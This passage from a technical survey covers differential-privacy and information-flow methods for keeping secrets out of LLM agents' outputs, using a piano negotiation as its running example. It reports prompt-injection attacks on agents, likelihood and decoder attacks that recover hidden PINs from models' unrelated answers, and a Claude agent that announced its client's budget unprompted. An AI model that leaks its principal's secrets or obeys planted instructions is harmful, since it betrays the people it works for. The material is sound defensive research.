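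The idea comes from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), where it was used to protect training data. They fine-tuned copies of a model on separate parts of a private dataset and pulled each copy's predictions toward those of a public model. Earlier methods added noise to the probabilities, which badly degraded the text. Flemings and colleagues instead relied on the randomness already present in sampling a token.

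### What the guarantee amounts to

Rényi divergences add up over the tokens of a text, so the accounting is simple. For T tokens, Thareja and colleagues give each group the bound

ε = T/(α − 1) · ln( (m − 1)/m + e^(4(α − 1)β)/m ) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The first term is the accumulated Rényi loss. The second is the price of translating that loss into the usual ε and δ.

Their strictest setting has T = 900, eight groups, order α = 2, a cap αβ of 0.01 and δ = 0.001. This makes β 0.005 and the logarithm in the first term about 0.0025, so the Rényi loss over 900 tokens is about 2.3. The second term, which depends on δ, is ln 1000, or about 6.9. The total ε is therefore about 9.2, and three quarters of it comes from δ.

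DP-Fusion's theorem compares a text that contains the PIN with one that contains none. On that basis, and leaving δ aside, an ε of 9.2 allows an observer to name the right four-digit PIN 97% of the time. If we instead count any two PINs as neighbours, the bound from the PIN table allows 49%.

Both figures are too pessimistic, because converting the Rényi loss to ε loses information. The Rényi loss can also bound the observer's success rate directly. A loss of 2.3 at order 2 means that, averaged over outputs written without the PIN, the squared ratio of an output's probability with the PIN to its probability without it is at most 9.7. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the observer guesses the PIN correctly at most √(9.7/10,000) of the time, or 3.1%. At a cap of 0.10, the Rényi loss is 24.6, and neither method gives a useful bound.

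For caps from 0.01 to 0.10, Thareja and colleagues report average ε from 16 to 66, but their formula gives 9.2 to 31.5. They don't explain the difference. They may have used 4αβ where the formula has 4β, since a lemma by Flemings and colleagues shows that two distributions each within αβ of the public one can be up to 4αβ apart. With 4αβ and a δ of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 16.1 to 65.2. Even an ε of 16 does not by itself prevent an observer from naming the PIN almost every time.

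They also found that the divergence usually stayed below the cap during generation, and suggest that designers could promise a smaller ε. That would be risky, because the divergence in a particular run depends on the secret. Flemings and colleagues point out that even checking such a figure against a privacy budget leaks some information.

### Other ways to limit a token

DP-Fusion pulls the output toward what the model would write without the secret. DP-Decoding, from *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022), instead mixes the model's next-token distribution q with a uniform distribution u over the vocabulary, sampling each token from λq + (1 − λ)u. At λ = 0.9, about one token in ten is drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The method was designed to protect training data, and Thareja and colleagues note that its exact guarantee for text in the context is still an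 open question.

DP-Prompt, by Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, limits the scores that the model gives to tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. It clips every score to a range from b₁ to b₂ and samples at temperature τ. A paraphrase of n tokens then satisfies pure differential privacy with

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/τ

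The protected unit is the whole document, a much stronger aim than hiding marked spans, but protecting it greatly reduces text quality. With 900 tokens, a logit range of 50 and a temperature of 0.75, ε is 120,000. Narrowing the range to 5 and raising the temperature to 1.75 turns the text into gibberish and still leaves an ε of about 5,100. Even at temperature 1, a range of 5 makes the best token at most 148 times as likely as the worst. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if all the others are equally bad, the best token gets a probability of only 0.15%.

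Utpala and colleagues judged their method by how well a classifier could still identify who wrote a film review after ChatGPT had paraphrased it, rather than relying on ε. The classifier's score fell by 46% if it had trained on ordinary reviews and by about a quarter if it had trained on paraphrases, while the reviews' sentiment remained just as easy to recognise.

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) observe that most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which are not secret. Their method, *InvisibleInk*, therefore clips more efficiently by running the model with and without the private text and clipping only the difference between the scores. In their medical example, these differences had a range about ten times narrower than the scores themselves, so a limit of 1 in each direction left more than 95% of them unchanged. InvisibleInk also samples only from a short list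 of plausible tokens. It chooses the list from the scores computed without the private text, so the choice reveals nothing about that text.

InvisibleInk writes synthetic text from a batch of B private references, following the general recipe in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). In that recipe, the model runs on many private records in parallel, a private selection step merges the predictions into one token, and every prompt receives that token before the next round. If C is the clipping limit, a single reference can shift the average score by at most C/B. Vinod and colleagues report that InvisibleInk needs about an eighth of the computation of the best earlier method for the same quality and privacy, and less than four to eight times the computation of unprotected generation.

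A role in a negotiation has only one brief, so B is 1 and there are no other records to hide it among. With C = 1 and a temperature of 1, ε could then be as high as 2 for each token and 200 for a 100-token message.

### The court cases

Thareja and colleagues compared DP-Fusion, DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators had marked eight kinds of personal information in the cases. This information made up 16% of the characters. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, paraphrased each case.

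The attacker in this experiment has the model's weights, the paraphrase, all of the original text except the group under attack, and five candidates for what that group contained. Random guessing would therefore succeed 20% of the time. The likelihood attack scores each candidate by how likely the model would be to produce the paraphrase if the original contained that candidate, and picks the highest-scoring one.

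| Method | Attack succeeds | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full original | 63% | 1.03 |
| Redaction, then paraphrase | 28% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, cap 0.01 | 26% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, cap 0.10 | 29% | 1.43 |
| DP-Prompt, range 50, temperature 0.75 | 57% | 4.26 |
| DP-Prompt, range 50, temperature 1.75 | 29% | 8.44 |
| DP-Decoding, λ = 0.9 | 66% | 3.96 |
| DP-Decoding, λ = 0.1 | 16% | 14.15 |

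Perplexity here measures how well each method's probabilities predict the original text, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. DP-Fusion clearly beats DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding, which either leak private information or produce unusable text.

DP-Fusion's advantage over plain redaction is tiny. The 300 attacks targeted names, code numbers and dates in 100 cases, so the gap between 28% and 26% comes to five attacks. Across seven caps, the success rate varied between 25% and 31% without a clear trend, which looks like chance. At the loosest of these caps, DP-Fusion closed about 8% of the perplexity gap between redaction and the full original. GPT-4o-mini judged that DP-Fusion's paraphrase kept more information than redaction's in 45% of comparisons at a cap of 0.01 and in 56% at 0.10.

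Redaction gives a stronger formal guarantee than DP-Fusion for the same tagged spans, although Thareja and colleagues count the guarantee as a further advantage of DP-Fusion. If the model never receives a name, the name can't influence its output, so ε is 0, apart from what the number of underscores reveals. The attack beats guessing on redacted text, probably because the rest of the case contains clues, but DP-Fusion doesn't remove those either. The only reason to prefer DP-Fusion is that it can keep more useful content.

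DP-Fusion needs far looser caps to keep much more detail. In a four-option multiple-choice test about details in the cases, Qwen answered 98% of questions correctly from the originals and 34% from redacted paraphrases. With DP-Fusion's paraphrases, it answered 37 to 38% correctly at caps of 0.01 and 0.1, 60% at a cap of 5 and 85% at a cap of 10. The likelihood attack succeeded 46% of the time at a cap of 5 and 56% at a cap of 10, not far below the 63% for unprotected paraphrases.

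Thareja and colleagues reply that the court cases contain too few secrets to show what the method can do. Redaction removes little from such texts, so DP-Fusion has little to restore. They repeated the test on 181 medical texts in which 56% of the characters were sensitive, and measured quality as similarity to the original, with a maximum of 1. Redacted paraphrases scored 0.50 and unprotected ones 0.84. With a cap of 10, DP-Fusion scored 0.83, and attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, compared with 69% on unprotected paraphrases.

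This supports their point about quality, but it is weaker evidence about privacy. These tests treated all secrets as a single group, for which a cap of 10 gives an ε of about 18,000 over 900 tokens. An ε that large guarantees no meaningful privacy, so the case for privacy depends on the attacks. Those attacks succeeded 12% of the time on redacted texts, well below the 20% that guessing achieves. Attacks that do worse than guessing are a poor test of privacy, and better ones might reveal much more.

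### What DP-Fusion costs

DP-Fusion needs one model run for the public text and one for each protected group, so the court cases took nine runs per token. The runs can happen in parallel, and Thareja and colleagues put the waiting time at roughly that of a single run, but the provider must still compute all nine. Merging the groups into one reduces this to two runs but raises the formula's ε from 9.2 to 24.9 at the same cap, because the other groups no longer dilute the secret's influence.

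The guarantee also covers only the spans the tagger finds. Any span it misses stays in the public text, where the model can copy it freely. The best tagger that Thareja and colleagues tried missed 3.9% of names and did worse on code numbers. When they used it instead of the human annotations, attacks on redaction succeeded 51% of the time on average, up from 28%. The success rate against DP-Fusion rose less, from 27–29% to 38–43%, but a modest number of missed spans still removed much of the protection.

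Tagging a buyer's brief would be harder than finding names, because the tagger would have to recognise that "I could stretch a bit if it comes with a stool" is about the price limit.

The proof also assumes that every sensitive token belongs to exactly one group and that one group reveals nothing about another. Real documents often violate this assumption. If a brief gives the limit as 900 in one place and mentions a tax refund of 900 "for the piano" in another, the tagger may put the two numbers in different groups. The secret then influences the output through both groups, so the bound for either group alone understates the leak.

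### Very long contexts

DP-Fusion has to process the context once for every group, so the computation it needs grows quickly with long documents. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends private inference to contexts of up to 1.8 million tokens, but it guards against the provider rather than against another role.

Before sending the text, the user's software turns each word into a vector, adds random noise and substitutes the word whose vector is nearest to the result. It then splits the altered text into chunks, typically 5,000 tokens long. The outside model reads one chunk at a time and updates a short set of notes, which it uses to answer the question at the end. Liu and colleagues trained the model to take good notes from altered text. The user's computer keeps a list of the substitutions and uses it to restore the original words in the answer.

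DP-MIND was tested with ε = 7 on questions whose answers require several facts scattered through a long text. Its answers contained the correct one 76% of the time when the text was 7,000 tokens long and 59% of the time when it was 1.8 million. A version of the same base model built for a million tokens fell from 46% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000.

Adding the noise to the input has an advantage over DP-Fusion: the privacy loss doesn't grow with the length of the answer or the number of questions about the same altered text, since the model's answers depend only on that text. But the ε of 7 can't be compared with DP-Fusion's because it comes from metric differential privacy, in which the exponent is ε times the distance between two inputs. Very different words therefore get little protection, and the distances add up over every word that changes.

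DP-MIND also gives no protection against another role who reads the final answer, because its last step deliberately puts the original words back. That suits a user reading about her own documents, but if a buyer's agent sent such an answer to the seller, the restored words could include the buyer's limit.

### Auditing the promises

Attacks can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't prove one. Auditors run an attack many times, with and without the secret, and convert its success rate into a lower bound on ε. When δ is 0, ε is at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. For example, if an attack reports the secret in 90% of the runs that contain it and 10% of the runs that don't, ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the lower bound exceeds the promised ε, either the proof or the software is wrong.

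Two groups have audited private in-context learning. In ordinary in-context learning, a developer puts worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitates them. The private versions split the examples across several prompts, run the model on each, and combine the answers with added noise or a random choice, so that no single example has much effect on the final answer.

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a distinctive marker among the examples in half of the runs and designed questions to reveal whether it was there. Defences that only instructed the model to keep secrets failed completely, as did one in which GPT-5 screened the answers for leaks. The GPT-5 screen did stop an ordinary attempt to make the model recite its prompt. Such a screen checks the text for the secret, but the attacker needs only some difference between the answers given with the secret and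 those given without it.

Against the differentially private methods, the attack became more successful as the guaranteed ε increased, as expected. At large ε, the measured ε levelled off far below the guaranteed value. Choi and colleagues traced this gap to the division of the examples among several prompts. With a single prompt, the measured ε came close to the guaranteed value. With several, the marker affected only one answer among many, which partly hid it even without noise. The formal analysis does not account for this extra protection.

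The same division reduces quality. A noisy vote on classification questions reached most of its achievable accuracy at a measured ε of about 0.4, but even without noise it was less accurate than ordinary in-context learning. A method for open-ended answers barely improved as the noise decreased. It averages the answers as vectors and returns the nearest candidate from a set that the model wrote without seeing the examples.

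In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026) made audits more precise by separating the model from the noise. The model's answers hardly vary at temperature zero, so they collected thousands of answers once and then simulated the noise hundreds of thousands of times with very little computation. When the noise was correct, their results were very close to the theory. For noisy voting with a guaranteed ε of 16, an attacker who saw only the outputs demonstrated an ε of about 15.1.

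With the original voting method's noise formula, the measured loss exceeded the same promised limit of 16, reaching 17.34 on a set of questions sorted by type and 17.30 on news articles. This formula sets the noise's standard deviation to 2√ln(1.25/δ)/ε, and its proof doesn't extend to large ε. With a promised limit of 8, the measured loss stayed within the limit, at about 7.9.

The excess of 1.34 makes the worst ratio of probabilities almost four times as large as promised. This hardly matters for a PIN, which an ε of 16 doesn't protect anyway. It is more worrying that a standard formula gave a false guarantee with no visible sign of the error. The private negotiation mechanism described earlier omits a factor that even this formula includes.

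Xia and colleagues found a worse error in the method that averages answers as vectors. Its designers assumed that replacing one example could move the average by at most 1, but the correct limit is 2 divided by the number of prompts. The error is harmless with two or more prompts. With only one prompt, the system adds half the noise it needs. In that case, the audit measured a privacy loss of 1.5 where the guaranteed limit was 1, and 25.2 where it was 16.

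They also planted a typical programming mistake, passing the variance of the noise to a function that expects the standard deviation. With a promised ε of 8, the measured privacy loss was 9.6. At small ε the mistake adds too much noise rather than too little, so a developer who tested only strict privacy settings would see no violation.

### From documents to roles

These methods are designed for documents, training data and prompt examples. None of these works tests whether one role can learn what another role has told the model, and neither audit covers DP-Fusion.

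The closest experiment is a chat test by Thareja and colleagues, in which DP-Fusion protected the answers to multiple-choice questions about a private passage. It again answered 37 to 38% correctly under strict caps. But the attack rates listed beside these results come from the paraphrasing experiment, so the test doesn't show what someone could learn from the answers, let alone from a series of well-chosen questions. Another test treated a web page or document from an untrusted source as the protected group, to limit how far planted instructions could steer the model. The instructions worked 51% of the time without protection and never at caps up to 1. This could help a mediator resist manipulation by one party, but it doesn't show that the other party's secrets are safe.

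The theorem would also hold in a negotiation, whatever the seller asks, provided that the tagger finds everything in the brief that bears on the limit. But the privacy loss grows with every reply. If the limit is the only group and the cap is 0.01, ε reaches about 27 after ten messages of 100 tokens.

A larger problem is that the buyer's agent has to act on the number. Suppose the buyer's limit is 900 and the seller asks for 950. An agent that knows the limit always refuses, while one that sees only underscores in its place might accept half the time. Under a cap of 0.01, DP-Fusion has to stay so close to the second agent's behavior that it would accept 950 about 45% of the time. The limit would stay fairly private, mainly because it would have little effect on the agent's decision.

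## Proofs that keep secrets out of a role's context

DP-Fusion lets the model read the buyer's limit and bounds how much that limit can affect each token it writes. A designer can instead keep the limit away from the model that writes to the seller. If that model's context never contains the 900 limit or anything computed from it, noninterference holds exactly for its messages, whatever the seller asks and however badly the model behaves.

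The limit is hard to enforce on "anything computed from it", because an agent reads files, calls tools, takes notes and writes summaries, and the limit can carry through all of these steps. Information-flow control tracks this with software that labels every piece of data, applies the label to whatever the data influences, and checks it before anything leaves the system.

### Labels and the join rule

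A label can simply be the set of people who may read the data. The limit of 900 gets {buyer}, and the seller's advertisement gets {buyer, seller}. Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Data may flow to a place with the same readers or fewer, so {buyer, seller} ⊑ {buyer}, but not the other way round. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection:

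{buyer, seller} ⊔ {buyer} = {buyer}

Under these rules, the limit moves through the system as follows:

1. The buyer writes "pay at most 900" in her brief, and the software labels the brief {buyer}.
2. The agent's context contains the brief and the advertisement, so its label is {buyer}.
3. The model writes "I can offer 750". The software can't tell how much the limit influenced this sentence, so the message inherits {buyer}.
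4. The agent tries to send the message. The seller reads that channel but isn't in the label, so the software blocks it.
5. The software asks the buyer. If she agrees, it changes the label of this one message to {buyer, seller} and sends it. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification.

The rule is safe but crude. If the model has read the brief, the software also blocks "Does it come with a stool?" That question could leak information, since an agent might ask about extras only when its client has money to spare. But an agent isn't very useful if it needs permission for every sentence.

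### A planner that passes on data it hasn't read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner that reduces the blocking by hiding data from the model until the model needs them. A planner is the part of an agent that decides, with the model's help, which tool to call next. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later tool calls, and the software fills in the value. If the buyer's limit is stored in a variable, it stays out of the context and the agent can ask about the stool.

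When the next step depends on what the variable contains, the planner can ask a quarantined model, a separate model call without access to tools, and restrict the answer to yes or no. If the seller asks for 850, the quarantined model reports whether that is within the limit, and the planner accepts or refuses without seeing the limit of 900. FIDES records the type of each answer in that answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes or no where it would block free text. Each answer still reveals up to one bit about the limit, so eight answers can be enough to identify it among 256 possible values.

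Before each tool call, FIDES can check two policies. The integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent through a channel only if everyone who reads the channel is allowed to read the data.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, secrets don't affect public data for any fixed sequence of steps, but they may affect which steps are chosen. FIDES can therefore stop an agent from copying its limit of 900 into a message, while still letting it accept 850 because of that limit. They argue that full noninterference would in effect ban using any tool that may write public data after one that may have read a secret.

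This seems a sensible compromise for a negotiator, because a useful buyer's agent has to let the limit affect which offers it accepts. But explicit secrecy doesn't cap what the seller can learn from a long series of decisions. The proof also assumes the model is deterministic, whereas deployed models usually sample.

The evaluation ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The basic planner in the comparison also tracks labels, but it puts every tool result straight into the context. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

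| Setting | Basic planner, no enforcement | Basic planner, enforced | FIDES, no enforcement | FIDES, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

With enforcement, the basic planner completed less than half as many tasks as it did without it in every setting except travel. FIDES had a much smaller drop, but it completed fewer tasks than the basic planner without enforcement, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With enforcement, FIDES outperformed the basic planner by 8 points on average, and by 16 with the reasoning model o1.

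No attack succeeded when the policies were enforced, while 152 succeeded against the basic planner without them. These attacks planted instructions in data that the agent would read, so the result is mainly evidence about manipulation and less about secrets between roles. In the tests, FIDES hid data only because they were untrusted, never because they were confidential. Its threat model treats the user's messages as public, so a deployment would have to give the buyer's brief a stricter label than the default.

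### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues prove a property much closer to full noninterference for every program in their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. This includes programs that the model writes and runs while an agent is running. The property, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, means that a secret can't change the probability of anything the seller sees, except through runs that never finish. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model.

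In the calculus, a conversation with the model also has a label, the join of the labels on everything the program has sent to it, and the replies inherit that label. A program can also fork a conversation by working in a temporary copy and then discarding it. The buyer's agent could discuss her limit with the model in a copy and leave the main conversation unchanged, but the answer it brings back still has the label {buyer}. If the program then tries to add a line to the public conversation only when the limit is above 850, the interpreter stops it, whatever the line says, because the line's presence or absence would reveal whether the limit is above 850.

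Stops like this one fall under the theorem's exception for unfinished runs. Garby and colleagues found that the leak this exception allows can grow in CaMeL, an earlier system in which a model writes a program and software tracks labels through it. CaMeL restarts failed programs from a loop outside the label tracking, so repeated failures can leak a secret one bit at a time. It also raised a variable's label only in the branch the program took, so the skipped branch could leak information too. CaMeL had these gaps even though its designers were careful, which is a good argument for proving properties of the software that actually runs.

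The theorem assumes that someone has labeled every source correctly and put a check at every exit. All data sources must be part of the program, and Garby and colleagues wrote their test tools as functions in the calculus rather than connecting real ones. The proof also assumes that the model's reply depends only on the conversation and chance. A server that let one customer's text affect another's replies would violate this assumption even if the program followed every rule of the calculus.

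On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, tried three times each with GPT-5.2, the agent written in the calculus completed 36 of 48 runs under full enforcement. CaMeL completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on. Part of this advantage comes from a command that lets the agent declare untrusted data trusted. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing that command lowered the same agent's score from 36 to 30.

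Garby and colleagues prove that no use of this command can leak a secret. The same construction can be reversed to release secrets while still protecting trusted data, but the theorem would then not cover how much of a secret gets out.

### Labels that outlast the conversation

The buyer's agent might work out her limit from her bank statements on Monday and negotiate on Tuesday. If the label disappeared with Monday's chat, the limit would be unprotected during the negotiation. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description, such as "highest price for the piano". It has to write a complete plan before any tool runs, and the step that retrieves the value also restores its label.

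SPA checks the whole plan in advance. Both branches of a condition inherit the condition's label, so SPA would reject the plan "if the limit is at least 850, accept the seller's price." The rejection depends only on the labels, so it reveals nothing about the 900. SPA's planning language also has no step for releasing a secret, so the buyer's agent can't bargain.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests. On AgentDojo, the planner completed 53.0% of tasks without enforcement and 29.0% with it. On the multi-request version, the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. Enforcement rejected about 53% of plans on AgentDojo, mostly because they used untrusted data in actions that require trusted data. The stored labels did little harm to memory, since later plans retrieved an existing earlier result in 89.9% of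 cases with enforcement and 95.4% without.

Few attacks in these tests succeeded even without enforcement, because the planner never reads tool results. On the original benchmark, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without enforcement and none succeeded with it. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of stored data.

Many agents also work through a shell, a command line that can run almost any program. A checker can't determine in advance what a command will read or change, so *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) monitors each command while it runs. It records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, then combines their labels with the label on the agent's context. It holds back file changes until they pass the policy check and blocks forbidden network requests. It also stores labels in the file system, so a note about the buyer's limit would still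 be labeled private after a restart.

When a policy blocks something, Flowsh can ask the user. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that can run every command. They tested both systems with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with and without someone to approve requests.

| Tasks | Approval | Completed, permissive sandbox | Completed, Flowsh |
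|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Available | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Office | None | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Available | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | None | 77.9% | 61.8% |

To be as safe as Flowsh, the permissive sandbox has to request approval for every action it can't verify is safe. It made 6.7 requests per completed office task, compared with 1.2 for Flowsh, and 9.7 per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 0.4. Without approvals, all 51 attacks on the permissive sandbox succeeded, while none of the 40 on Flowsh did. Flowsh took 17 to 34% more time and used 17 to 55% more tokens.

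The averages don't separately show the case most like a negotiation, in which the agent works with both confidential data and untrusted text. On office tasks of this kind, Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and only 6 of 27 without them.

Some of the blocking comes from over-labelling. Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it, and it gives everything a command writes the same label. If one command saves a list of piano shops and then opens the buyer's brief, the list becomes private too. Tracking the data inside each program would be more precise, but Kim and colleagues note that this would need separate machinery for each programming language and slow programs down.

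### Splitting the data by access

A designer can also limit what enters the context. *Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early design of this kind, divides the work between two models. One model, the minimizer, reads the task and the user's whole file and selects the fields the task requires. The other talks to the outsider and receives only those fields from the file. Nothing the outsider writes reaches the minimizer, and only the user can approve sharing more.

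The test of AirGapAgent used 20 invented people, with 26 facts each, and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private facts from plain questions, but only 45% when the questioner invented a pretext for asking. AirGapAgent protected 97% in both cases. But it correctly answered only 89% of legitimate plain questions, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent.

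No trick can extract a fact that the second model never received, but there is no proof that the minimizer withholds the right facts. On the full set of tasks, it withheld exercise habits in only 40% of the cases where they were irrelevant, and age in 50%. When the task description gave only a general area, such as health care, average protection from plain questions fell from 97% to 69%.

Another problem is that the minimizer reads everything, so under the join rule its output should carry the strictest label in the file. Passing its selection to the second model is therefore already a release, and a language model controls it. For the piano buyer, a minimizer could usefully keep the flood and the divorce out of the negotiator's context, but not the limit, which the task requires.

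All of this assumes that the secrets are in contexts and not in the model's weights. That isn't true when a company trains one model on documents from several departments. The company could train a separate model for each access level, but each would then learn from much less text. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) divide the access levels into two groups, train a model on each group, and combine the predictions so that a token scores highly only if both models score it highly. For users with a particular access level, they also train the other group's model on that level's documents, so that both models have been trained on what these users may read.

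To compare the models, DOMBA divides each token's probability by the geometric mean of all the token probabilities in that model, which gives a relative probability r. In the strictest version, the combined score of a token t is

score(t) = min(r₁(t), r₂(t))

and the software then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Suppose only the first model has seen the buyer's file, and it gives "900" a relative probability of 1,000, while the second gives it 2. An ordinary average would be 501, but the minimum is 2.

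Segal and colleagues prove that the combined model's relative probability for any token is at most √D times that of either model. D is the typical factor (again a geometric mean) by which the two models disagree about a token. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a smaller factor. In their experiments the largest factor was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for ordinary averaging.

The method kept most of the benefit of training on all the documents. On recipes that a user was allowed to see, DOMBA's perplexity (lower is better) was 16.9, compared with 27.9 for separate models and 15.6 for one unprotected model. But Segal and colleagues used a model with 117 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and DOMBA has to run two models for every token. The bound compares the combined model with its two parts, not with a model trained without the secret, so it isn't differential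 privacy. If the buyer's limit appears in both groups of documents, both models may learn it, and taking the minimum then wouldn't protect it.

### Releases, wrong labels and delays

The proofs stop helping once a buyer's agent releases something that depends on the buyer's limit, which it must do to close a deal. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an ideal approver refused every tool call that an attack had influenced and accepted all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps people decide better.

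Even an attentive buyer could easily miss a leak, because each offer may look harmless on its own while the series reveals the limit, as with Alice's insurance budget. The labels show that the limit may have influenced each message, but not how much.

Flowsh's tested policy automatically lets a command send private data to anyone as long as only trusted data have influenced the agent, and FIDES can work the same way. The rationale for this exception is that an agent nobody has manipulated shares secrets only on purpose. Anthropic's market experiment suggests that such an agent can also share them unintentionally. One Claude agent announced its 100-dollar budget in its opening post without any pressure from a seller. The exception would allow such a post if the agent had read only its own client's brief. Kim and colleagues point out that operators can remove the exception, but this may lead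 to more approval requests and fewer completed tasks.

The theorems also assume the labels are correct. If the buyer mentions her limit in a note that the system treats as public, every check can work as designed and still disclose the 900. Flowsh gives all data from one web address the same label, although a site may host both public and private pages. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clean test of enforcement, but an operator wouldn't know the attacks in advance.

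Finally, these proofs don't cover leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets, and a result in the LLMbda calculus consists only of a conversation and a value. Approval requests make this problem worse, because a message that has to wait for the buyer's permission arrives later than one that doesn't. The seller can infer from a long pause that her question touched on something private, even if the buyer refuses permission and the agent sends a stock reply.

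## Experiments on secrets that show in unrelated answers

Many deployed agents don't track labels and rely instead on an instruction to keep the secret private. When Fairoze and colleagues asked eight proprietary models for the secret directly, the models refused all 160 requests. But when the researchers asked for something harmless, such as a list of random numbers, they could often work out the secret from the answers.

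Refusing isn't enough for noninterference, which requires any given list to be equally likely whatever PIN is in the context.

### Reading a PIN from lists of numbers

Fairoze and colleagues gave each model a random secret of one, two, four or eight digits and told it never to reveal, hint at or encode the secret. Their observer sees only the text of the answers. To prepare the observer, the researchers collected answers to 18 kinds of harmless request, using 1,000 secrets of each length, and trained small language models to predict the secret from the answers. They then used these decoders to play the guessing game described earlier, one digit at a time.

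The decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for guessing. For eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of the individual digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. They recovered 99% of single-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% from GPT-5.4 nano, but did no better than chance on either model when secrets had four or more digits.

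The 82% came from an adaptive attack, in which each request depended on the digits recovered so far. Fixed requests recovered 44% on Opus 4.6. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive attack recovered 23%, compared with 44% for fixed requests.

These results are best cases for an attacker, because the researchers report only the request and decoder that leaked most for each model and secret length. Selecting the best result after the test inflates the recovery rate, but it can't explain an increase from the 0.01% expected by chance to 82%. The decoders had also seen every two-digit test secret in training, which a real attacker could easily arrange because there are only 100. Almost none of the four-digit test secrets had appeared in training, so the decoders must have learned a general pattern to recover them. By the earlier formula for guessing a whole PIN, a system that allows 82% recovery has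 an ε of at least 10.7.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, studied a stronger observer, who has the model's weights and knows the wording of the prompt around the PIN. They put a four-digit PIN into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. The observer then uses a likelihood attack like the one on the paraphrased court cases, giving each candidate PIN s the score

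score(s) = Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · log P(yᵢ | s)

Here P(yᵢ | s) is the probability of the i-th list when the prompt contains s, and Tᵢ is the list's length in tokens.

This works because answers are, on average, most likely under the context that produced them. Let s* be the true PIN. Averaged over lists written with s*, the difference log P(y | s*) − log P(y | s) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of lists, which is positive unless they are identical. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves from this that a model's answers to unrelated questions identify the prompt behind them, given the same weights, some mild conditions and unlimited samples. In one experiment, a model with a hidden prompt to love a certain animal continued thousands of number sequences. A search method recovered a prompt naming the animal from those sequences in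 18 of 20 runs. However, the hidden prompt also told the model to let its love show, which is the opposite of a secrecy instruction.

Each list can be weak evidence. If each of 20 lists favours one PIN by a factor of about 1.6, together they favour it by a factor of about 10,000, which is enough to raise its chance from 1 in 10,000 to roughly even.

Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. They recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, and another 12 were among their top five guesses. In an earlier trial with 12 other PINs, they could not recover any PIN from one to three lists.

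The task is much easier with fewer candidates. When the researchers limited the possibilities to four PINs or no PIN, a single list was enough to identify the right case 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The piano seller's task is closer to this one, because the seller can rule out most limits in advance.

The attack also works only when answers vary. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen3-8B wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and accuracy fell to 20%, the chance rate.

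### Memories, stories and jokes

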